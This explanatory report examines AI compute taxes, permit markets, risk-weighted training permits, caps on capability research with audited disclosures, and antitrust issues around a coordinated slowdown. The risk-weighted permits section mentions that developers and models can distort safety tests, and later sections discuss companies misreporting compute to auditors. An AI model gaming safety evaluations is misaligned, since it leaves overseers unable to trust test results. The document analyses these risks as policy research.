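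| | Cuts cost more than expected | Cuts cost less than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $30 million | Companies cut 20 units | Companies cut 40 units |
| Cap | Companies cut 30 units and permits cost $40 million | Companies cut 30 units and permits cost $20 million |

If every unit does $30 million of harm, the tax works better, because companies cut exactly those units that cost less to give up than the harm they cause. The cap can make them spend $40 million to prevent $30 million of harm. But if the harm climbs steeply as the total rises, cutting only 20 units could be disastrous, and the cap is better. Weitzman's formula for the tax's average advantage over the cap is

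$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 (c - b)}{2c^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, $c$ is how fast the cost of another cut rises, and $b$ is how fast the benefit of another cut falls. In the example $\sigma^2 = 100$ and $c = 1$. With constant harm, $b = 0$ and the tax is better by $50 million. With $b = 3$, the cap is better by $100 million.

A tax suits pollution from generating electricity fairly well, since each extra kilowatt-hour does about as much damage as the one before. A cap would suit a catastrophic risk that jumped once total computing power passed a known level, but nobody knows of such a level. A government can also combine the two by issuing a fixed number of permits, setting a minimum auction price, and selling extra permits if the price gets too high.

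### What current AI taxes are for

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute its costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. These aims call for different designs, because the more a tax leads companies to change their conduct, the less money it raises.

Most American proposals are mainly about money. The table draws on Leddy's survey of federal proposals in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* and gives the stage each had reached by August 2026.

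| Measure | What it charges for | Main purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | Electricity used by data centers | Revenue | In force from July 2026 to June 2028 |
| Salinas bill, H.R. 10102 | The same, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Revenue for housing, public lands and clean-up | Introduced in August |
| Warner bill, S. 5054 | Ends a tax break for most AI data centers | Revenue, with an incentive for greener buildings | Introduced in July |
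| Wyden proposal | Data-center operators' gross receipts | Revenue, partly for displaced workers | White paper in August |
| Casar bill, H.R. 10044 | AI tokens or AI revenue | Revenue for jobs, and slower job loss | Introduced in August |
| Sanders bill, S. 4825 | Half of the largest AI companies' stock, once | Public ownership | Introduced in June |

Virginia's tax on the electricity data centers use, the first of its kind, is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, whatever the source of the power (Virginia General Assembly, *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. It also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment (Wingfield, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026), so it still subsidizes the machines whose electricity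 it taxes.

At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, data centers reach the $600 million limit once they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Using more doesn't raise the industry's total bill, although an operator that expands faster than the others pays a larger share of it. The limit makes the state's maximum revenue predictable but weakens the incentive to save power.

The rate is also too low to affect decisions about training. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts. At 50% utilization, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take about 56 million chip-hours and 79 million kilowatt-hours, so the tax would be about $865,000. If the chips rented for $2 an hour, the run would cost $112 million, and the tax would add less than 1%.

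A tax set to match the damage from pollution would be higher than Virginia's. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin for 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly five times Virginia's rate. Bornstein and Bedi object that a flat rate penalizes data centers that run on clean power, which is also true of Virginia's tax.

Companies try to reduce whatever a tax measures. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on electricity use rewards efficient training methods, whereas a tax on reserved capacity rewards predictable demand. Ohio already has a charge similar to a tax on reserved capacity. Large data centers there must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, so a company that reserves far more than it needs loses money.

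Senator Warner's bill also aims to change conduct. AI data centers could no longer deduct the full cost of equipment at once unless their buildings had a gold or platinum environmental rating. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill covers sites that use at least 20% of their capacity for AI but gives no method for calculating that share.

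Governments could also tax chips. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on computer equipment, along with tariffs and export fees on AI chips. Few companies make advanced chips, so a government would have few sellers to watch. But a buyer pays the tax only once, and it doesn't make a dangerous training run more expensive than a harmless one.

Governments could also cap the building of computing capacity. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would limit their total production of chips and robots, auction tradable permits to build them, and share the proceeds among citizens. Companies would pay before building anything, so the charge would be harder to evade than a later tax on what they own.

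### Taxing tokens

Developers already count tokens to bill their largest customers, so a token tax needs little new measurement. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the Casar bill in the table, was introduced on August 6 and sent to two House committees. It would charge a company 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

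Casar said in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that charging the higher of the token and revenue charges stops companies from avoiding the tax by changing what counts as a token. At the starting rates, the token charge would be higher only if a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue, which might happen if it gave many of them away. Most companies would probably pay the revenue charge.

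In The American Prospect, Casar wrote that the tax should both slow job loss and fund a jobs program. These aims partly conflict, because a tax that led employers to keep their workers would raise less money for the program. Tying the rate to unemployment helps, since the tax then raises the most when the program needs the money.

The tax is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because their developers may sell no tokens. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, explains that a company deploying such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. To apply this rule, someone would have to determine why the company had fewer workers.

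A badly chosen unit can make a tax arbitrary. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) notes that Senator Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data. A model with 500 billion parameters does about 500 times as much computing on 10 kilobytes of text as a model with 1 billion, yet both amounts of computing would count as one unit.

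None of these measures would let a developer pay less for making its models safer, but the money they raise could pay for inspectors. Faivre and Cen add that a tax has a practical advantage because Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

### A permit market for running models

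Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits for inference, the computing a model does when people use it. They leave out training because they think a cap on it would damage research. They aim to cut pollution and help smaller companies compete, not to make models safer.

Each year the government would give company $i$ free permits according to the rule

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i$$

where $O_i$ is the company's output, $B$ is a benchmark for how much of the regulated quantity a unit of output should need, and $C_i$ is an adjustment, normally 1. Carbon markets use the same rule. For a steelmaker, $O_i$ is tons of steel and $B$ is the carbon dioxide allowed per ton. California has set benchmarks at 90% of the industry's average. A company that does better than the benchmark has permits to sell or save for later years, and one that does worse must buy permits, cut back or pay a heavy penalty.

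Bornstein and Bedi measure output in FLOP and set the benchmark in watts per FLOP. The idea is easier to follow with output measured in queries answered and the benchmark in FLOP per query. Suppose two firms each answer a billion queries, using an average of $8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per query across both firms. A benchmark set at 90% of that average is $7.2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per query.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Both |
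|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per query | $6 \times 10^{14}$ | $10 \times 10^{14}$ | |
| Total FLOP used | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | $10 \times 10^{23}$ | $16 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Free permits | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $14.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Surplus or shortage | $+1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $-2.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $-1.6 \times 10^{23}$ |

Even if Firm B buys all of A's spare permits, it will still be short by $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The two firms must therefore cut their combined use by that amount, which is 10%. B might send easy questions to a smaller model. If A could save computing more cheaply, it would do so and sell B more permits. If B made the whole cut, the average would fall to $7.2 \times 10^{14}$ and next year's benchmark to about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$, so the pressure to cut would continue.

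However, the scheme limits computing per query, not total computing. If both firms answered twice as many queries, they would get twice as many permits, so total computing could still grow as fast as demand.

### The proof and its weak point

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses fewer FLOP under their scheme. In their model, a company that uses $x$ FLOP loses $x^{-k}$ through imperfect performance, where $k$ is positive, so more computing means a smaller loss. It also pays $a$ for each FLOP. Without permits, it maximizes

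$$u(x) = -x^{-k} - ax$$

which is highest at

$$x^{*} = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

Now give the company permits for $F$ FLOP and let it sell $y$ of them at price $b$. (If $y$ is negative, it is buying.) It gains $by$, and its use and sales together can't exceed $F$. An unused permit is worth money, so the company sells every one it does not need, and $y = F - x$. Substituting this gives

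$$u(x) = -x^{-k} - (a+b)x + bF \qquad\qquad x^{*} = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

Since $a + b$ is larger than $a$, the company uses less. A free permit has the same effect as a tax of $b$ because a company that uses the permit can't then sell it. With $k = 1$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.03$, use falls from 10 units to 5. The company ends up better off if its free permits cover more than about 6.7 units.

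The weak point is that $F$ stays fixed in the proof, whereas the allocation rule gives a company more permits when its output rises. If output means FLOP, as in the paper, then $F = mx$, where $m$ is the number of FLOP the company may run for each FLOP of output. It equals the benchmark divided by the company's own watts per FLOP, times the adjustment. The best choice becomes

$$x^{*} = \left(\frac{k}{a + b(1-m)}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

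| Permits | Units of computing the company uses |
|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 |
| Fixed amount, as in the proof | 5 |
| 0.9 per unit used | 8.8 |
| 1 per unit used | 10 |
| 1.2 per unit used | 15.8 |

A company that beats the benchmark by enough to earn 1.2 permits per unit would use more computing than it would without the scheme, because each extra unit brings it spare permits to sell. Basing permits on output in earlier years, as the EU carbon market does, would delay this effect but not remove it.

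Measuring output in queries avoids this problem, since a firm gains nothing by spending more FLOP on each answer. But a query can be a one-line question or a day's work by an AI agent, so a firm could earn extra permits by splitting one job into many queries.

The benefit to small companies is also doubtful. The scheme would cover only companies that use more than a minimum amount of computing power, so the smallest start-ups would get no permits to sell. Large companies may be the most efficient, too. Google has cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, according to a company paper that Bornstein and Bedi cite.

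The scheme can also penalize safety work. Suppose Firm B spends $10^{14}$ of its FLOP per query on a second model that checks answers for dangerous instructions. Removing that check would save $10^{23}$ FLOP over a billion queries, and B would no longer need to buy permits for them. A regulator could offset this by raising $C_i$ for safer companies. Bornstein and Bedi would use $C_i$ mainly to reward clean energy and penalize misconduct, but they also suggest a separate incentive for safety, in which a developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period.

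### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits for training that do depend on safety. The system would work as follows:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability.
2. It caps the total computing power for those runs over a set period.
3. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, which gives the developer a risk multiplier.
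4. The developer obtains permits for its training compute times the multiplier, and can trade them.
5. Inspectors audit developers at random, with penalties that increase for repeat violations.

A developer's bill is then

$$\text{cost} = P \times w \times C$$

where $P$ is the permit price, $w$ is the multiplier and $C$ is training compute. Christoph gives no prices or multipliers, so assume a permit for $10^{18}$ FLOP costs $1. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost $100 million with a multiplier of 1, $50 million with 0.5 and $200 million with 2. A developer that could bring its multiplier down from 2 to 0.5 would save $150 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on better safeguards.

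This works only if evaluators assign the multiplier accurately. Suppose the safeguards cost $120 million, and evaluators wrongly give a careful developer a multiplier of 2 a fifth of the time, and a careless one 0.5 just as often. The careful developer then pays $80 million for permits on average and the careless one $170 million. The difference is now only $90 million, so the safeguards no longer pay for themselves. If evaluators did no better than chance, the difference would be zero.

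Gaming the evaluation is a worse problem than random error. If a developer could get the lower multiplier by spending $10 million on looking good in the evaluation, it would gain $140 million, compared with $30 million from installing the safeguards. Developers and models can distort safety tests in many ways, so the multiplier should also depend on results that are harder to fake, such as whether hired testers can steal the model's weights.

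Evaluators also can't test a model before it exists, but the developer needs its permits before training. A regulator could require enough permits for a multiplier of 2 at first, then refund the difference if the finished model did well in the evaluation. This would tie up $150 million in the example, which is easier for a large company than for a small one.

The multiplier also changes how much computing the cap allows. With permits for $10^{27}$ FLOP, developers could use $2 \times 10^{27}$ if they all had a multiplier of 0.5, but only $5 \times 10^{26}$ if they all had a multiplier of 2. This fourfold difference makes sense if the safer developers pose a quarter of the risk per FLOP. But if evaluators became more lenient over time, total computing would rise without any public decision to loosen the cap.

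The reward also shrinks with the size of the training run. At the same price, a developer using $10^{25}$ FLOP would save at most $15 million, even if the model were just as dangerous. Such cases would become more common as better training methods reduced the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

### When dearer computing makes developers less safe

A uniform tax on computing power raises the cost of safety work along with everything else that uses it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how such a tax affects developers in a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

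Let $X_p$ be the computing a developer spends on performance and $X_s$ what it spends on safety. Leaving out constants, the model assumes

$$p = X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

where $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set how fast performance and safety improve with computing. The important number is $\theta$, which measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

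When developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

To see why, suppose the price leads a developer to cut both kinds of computing by half. The odds of safety are then multiplied by $0.5^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1.5$, they rise by 19%, because the weaker system is so much easier to make safe. With $\theta = 0.5$, they fall by 16%, because the loss of safety work matters more. (In the full model, developers choose how to divide the cut, and Jensen and colleagues solve for this numerically.)

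Jensen and colleagues think a significant conflict between performance and safety is probably the more likely case, but even a significant conflict does not guarantee that $\theta$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$. A tax on computing could therefore do harm even if everyone paid it honestly. By the same formula, a tax that reduced only $X_p$ would raise safety whenever $\theta$ was positive, but the regulator would have to tell the two kinds of computing apart.

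Charging developers different prices for computing power can make a disaster more or less likely. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may instead intensify the race, and it often makes a disaster more likely even when it goes to a developer that is somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals.

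This is relevant to risk-weighted permits, which make computing cheaper for some developers than for others. The comparison isn't exact, because developers in the model get the subsidy whatever they do, while those under Christoph's proposal would have to earn it with safeguards. The model also fixes the size of the prize and does not let developers enter or leave the race.

### How far the carbon analogy holds

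A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, but the harm from a FLOP depends on how it is used. It may help train a weather model, a model that is dangerous, or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, and a less direct one than a model's capabilities. Christoph agrees that "Compute is not harm" and sees permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

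Most carbon markets let companies save permits for later, which does little harm because warming depends mainly on total emissions over many years. Saving is riskier for AI training if the danger comes from a single very large run, because a developer could save permits for several years and use them all on one run. A permit scheme for training should therefore limit saving or cap the computing power used in any single run.

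Christoph also acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run. In the example, this could save the whole $100 million. Splitting saves much less if a company pays for all its computing above a yearly allowance, because dividing the work doesn't change the total. But the charge would also cover computing for ordinary research and customer service, unless the regulator could separate them from training.

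Companies could also move abroad. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds argues against AI taxes because a taxed industry "goes elsewhere", and he would rather see decisions made in America than in China. Lautz and colleagues make a similar point about data centers. Bornstein and Bedi call the problem "AI leakage" and would give permits away to reduce it. Free permits lower the average cost of staying, but the government gives up the auction revenue that Christoph wants to spend on audits and safety research in poorer countries.

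Virginia's experience suggests that companies' threats to leave don't always prevent a tax. Technology companies had long defended their tax breaks there by threatening to go elsewhere, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Legislators passed the tax anyway, partly because other states were considering restrictions. A 100-megawatt data center running at full load would pay about $9.6 million a year. A much larger charge would give companies more reason to move. A tax on tokens is harder to escape by moving, because a government can tax what a company sells to residents, wherever the chips are.

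Permits can also be too plentiful. The EU issued too many in the early years of its carbon market, and their price crashed. The same could easily happen with computing, because efficiency improves so fast. If the two firms in the earlier example learned to answer queries with 30% less computing while the number of permits stayed the same, they would need only $11.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP but hold permits for $14.4 \times 10^{23}$. The permits would be worth nothing, and so would any discount for safety. A minimum auction price would help, provided the government sold the permits instead of giving them away.

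Christoph replies that the EU later tightened its cap, and that covered emissions have fallen by about 47%. Government subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to that fall. Tightening a cap also takes time, which matters more in AI, where models' abilities can change within a few months.

Christoph replies more broadly that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". This argument is more convincing for carbon than for computing. A carbon price that is too low still discourages emissions, but Jensen and colleagues show that a price on computing can make a disaster more likely. Christoph also points to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets despite similar problems with measurement and gaming. But before the 2008 financial crisis, those rules treated highly rated mortgage securities as safe, and banks bought large amounts of them, many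 of which then collapsed in value. A multiplier that wrongly rated one kind of model as safe would encourage developers to build more of them.

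## Limiting the share of computing power spent on capability research

A uniform tax on computing power also raises the cost of safety work. An allocation limit can largely avoid this by restricting only capability research, meaning the experiments, data work and training runs that make models more capable.

Interest in such limits grew after July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,000 had signed by early August, in a personal capacity. According to The AI Daily Brief, the letter argues that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", or delaying when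 AI reaches a given level of capability. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) objects that nobody has settled how this would work.

### Compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed answer so far comes from Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Their plan starts with compute allocation disclosures, which are audited reports of how a company divides its computing power among uses. A company might publish one every two weeks, as follows:

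1. It logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
3. It classifies each job as capability work or something else, using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much computing power sat idle.
4. It publishes the share for each use, its methods and conversion rates, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from its non-capability research.
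5. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Converting chip-hours to computing power can greatly change the share attributed to research. If a company runs 10,000 H100s for its customers and 10,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast, for capability research, then research takes 50% of the chip-hours but 71% of the computing power.

The random sample makes it risky for a company to label capability research as something else. If capability research made up 10% of the computing power in the non-capability category, a sample of 30 projects, weighted by computing power, would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If it made up 2%, the chance would be 45% for one disclosure and 91% over four. But someone would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from the company's description.

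Dean and Larsen give an example disclosure and show how it might look after a company moved computing power away from capability research.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
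| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capability total falls from 66% to 20%, because Dean and Larsen also count customer work that feeds into training. The company gives up research but has far more computing power to sell, so the change costs it less than switching off the same chips would.

### How much a cap would slow progress

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic procedure isn't robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even when companies have that incentive. If this means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows. To be sure that no company used more than 15%, a regulator would have to set the cap at 9%.

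Dean and Larsen also roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The estimate depends on when that period would otherwise begin and how fast it would go. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's own staff gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the full automation of coding, which they treat as the start of the intelligence explosion. Dean and Larsen think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and would use it to set up a more lasting policy.

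Capping the share of computing power spent on capability research also doesn't stop the total amount from growing. If a company cut that share from 66% to 15% but doubled its computing power every year, after a little over two years its capability research would use as much computing power as it did before the cut.

The size of the delay also depends on how much computing power researchers need to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It predicts that halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because finding better methods takes computing power too. This assumes that AI doesn't start to speed up its own software research. The paper found the predicted relationship between training compute and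 time horizon in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but this doesn't show whether running fewer experiments would slow the discovery of new methods.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing power used to develop 36 improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the computing power required doubled each year. Barnett nevertheless doubts that compute caps alone would slow such progress much. If many good ideas can be tested with little computing power, a capped company could keep those experiments and drop the ones that need more.

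A cap on capability research still has an advantage over a rule that only delays large training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that researchers could keep improving their methods during the delay. Capabilities might then jump when training resumed, and a rival could steal the unused improvements in the meantime.

### Minimum shares, older models and risk limits

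*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) sets out four rules that the US government could impose. It proposes starting with the simplest and working toward the hardest, with either minimum shares or a limit on newer models in between.

| Rule | What it makes more worthwhile | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power must serve customers | Selling existing models | It leaves nothing for safety research, so it can only be temporary |
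| At least 70% must serve customers and 25% must go to published safety work | Selling existing models and doing safety research | A fixed share buys most of its extra time early, when the danger is lower |
| Only models trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Getting more out of older models | Auditors must be able to tell when a model is doing AI research |
| A company may create at most a 1% risk of catastrophe a month | Anything that assessors accept as lowering the risk | Assessors can be wrong or give in to pressure |

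Enforcing a minimum for safety research would normally require auditors to distinguish it from capability research. Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of that work by requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from research that counts toward the minimum. Suppose a company used its safety allocation to look for a more efficient training method. The experiments cost $10 million, and the method would be worth $30 million if kept secret but only $5 million once every rival had it. The company would make $20 million by keeping the method secret and lose $5 million by publishing it, so it would have no reason to use its safety allocation for this work.

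Publication can discourage safety research too, because a company may not want to test its safeguards on its best models if publishing the results would reveal how they work. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let auditors approve exceptions. They would also start with a 5% minimum, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability research.

The nine-month rule has a larger effect when progress is faster. If AI's usefulness for research doubled every year, the newest models would be about 1.7 times as useful as nine-month-old ones. If it doubled every three months, they would be eight times as useful. The rule would also encourage companies to sell a new model before using it for research, so the public would find out sooner what it could do. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors a compute cap,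 which slows research immediately, but suggests that the best policy would combine the two.

A risk limit rewards safety most directly. A company could meet it by using a safer but less efficient design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing one that misbehaved. These steps would not help it comply with the other rules. Lifland and colleagues would have several outside assessors estimate each company's risk in advance and average the estimates.

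They acknowledge that a 1% risk of catastrophe each month is enormous. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 42%, rising to 60% over 30 months. A monthly limit therefore doesn't cap the total risk unless the regulator tightens it over time. A government could also abuse a risk limit more easily than a limit on computing use, because an assessor's bias is harder to prove than a false record of computing use.

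IFP, an American think tank, would make such restrictions conditional. Once automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, the government would give companies incentives to move resources to other uses, such as new AI applications. This would place little burden on companies before the threshold, but it would give them a reason to avoid finding out that their research had passed it.

### Commitments to spend a set share on safety

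Companies could also voluntarily commit a share of their computing power to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had published no schedule or accounts for outsiders to check. The pledge also covered a fixed amount, which would have shrunk to 2% of the total if the company's computing power had grown tenfold.

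ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a promise tied to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes partly from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. Companies may accept this more readily than an immediate cap, because they pay nothing until models improve. For the same reason, signing it says little about whether they will keep it. And a share of spending measures effort rather than results, so a company could meet the target with useless experiments.

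Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two in a mathematical model. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

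This seems to conflict with Dean and Larsen's plan, which gives customers more. But Gan's regulator also limits how long any capability can be delayed, while Dean and Larsen's plan is meant to cause delay. Gan's results also depend on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

### How companies could get around a limit

Safety and capability research overlap, since some safety training also makes a model more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole but makes such safety work compete with the company's most profitable research for room under the cap. Lifland and colleagues suggest instead that auditors estimate how much a company gains from the capability side effects of its safety research, and that regulators adjust the required share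 to match.

Misreporting is a more familiar problem. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, where a violation carries a fine of at most $1 million. If a company that uses $10 billion of computing power a year secretly moved 5% of it from customers to research, it would gain $500 million worth of research computing, so the fine would not deter it. Dean and Larsen would therefore move the disclosures into financial reports or a dedicated law as soon as possible, so that false figures carried serious penalties. They expect executives facing such penalties to check the figures themselves, though staff could still deceive them.

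An auditor must also look for computing power that is missing from the log. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing depends on this check, including rules about safeguards or older models, because a company could break any of them on chips the auditor didn't know about. A company could also evade the rules by renting computing power from another company or doing research through a partner.

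Customer data creates another gap. In the reallocated example, 52% of the computing power serves customers. If the company trained on the results of a third of that work, about 17% of its computing power would count toward a 15% cap before it ran any experiments. It would have to give up much of this data or hide its use. Some customers also pay for the company not to keep their conversations, which leaves the auditor less to examine. Even if it trained on no conversations, the company could spend its extra revenue on more chips, and the same percentage of a larger total allows more research.

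### Foreign competitors

A domestic cap doesn't bind companies abroad. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American methods and training on American models' outputs. They conclude that the US could slow down alone for about a year at most.

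Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, is more optimistic, because the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China put half of its computing power into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much as China left for other uses. The US could therefore restrict research and still deploy far more AI than China. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company's 3.5-fold advantage in computing power makes its research only about 1.9 times faster, because more experiments bring diminishing returns. Cutting research computing power should therefore slow research less than proportionally, which helps the US stay competitive but also makes the cap less effective at slowing AI.

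Both arguments depend on security. If China can steal a model's weights, the United States can quickly lose its lead, however much either country spends on research. Published safety work would also be available to Chinese companies.

An international agreement could provide more time, but governments would need stronger checks than a domestic regulator uses. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the technical tools for these checks aren't ready. Today, a treaty to pause training would probably mean closing data centers, with inspectors and satellites to confirm the closures.

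### When companies agree on restraint

Even without a law, each company might accept a cap if its rivals did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each earn 3 per fortnight if both keep to the cap and 2 if both exceed it. If only one exceeds it, that company earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In any single fortnight, a company therefore earns more by exceeding the cap, whatever the other does.

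Regular disclosures can change this, because they let each company keep to the cap only as long as the other does. Over ten fortnights, two companies that keep to it earn 30 each. One that cheats and is exposed after the first fortnight earns $5 + 9 \times 2 = 23$, but one that goes undetected for four fortnights earns 32, more than if it had complied. Cheating also earns more when only two fortnights are left, 7 compared with 6 for complying. A company that thought it was about to win the race would therefore have little reason to keep its promise.

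Such an arrangement may also violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

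Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

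The subscribers want an injunction and triple damages. If a court found that an agreement had cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month for a year (invented figures), the companies would owe $3.6 billion. The risk of damages that large could discourage even lawful cooperation on safety.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down alone. But the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories say competition prevents companies from doing that, and the lawsuit cites their letter as an early sign of coordination.

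The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, with little success. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

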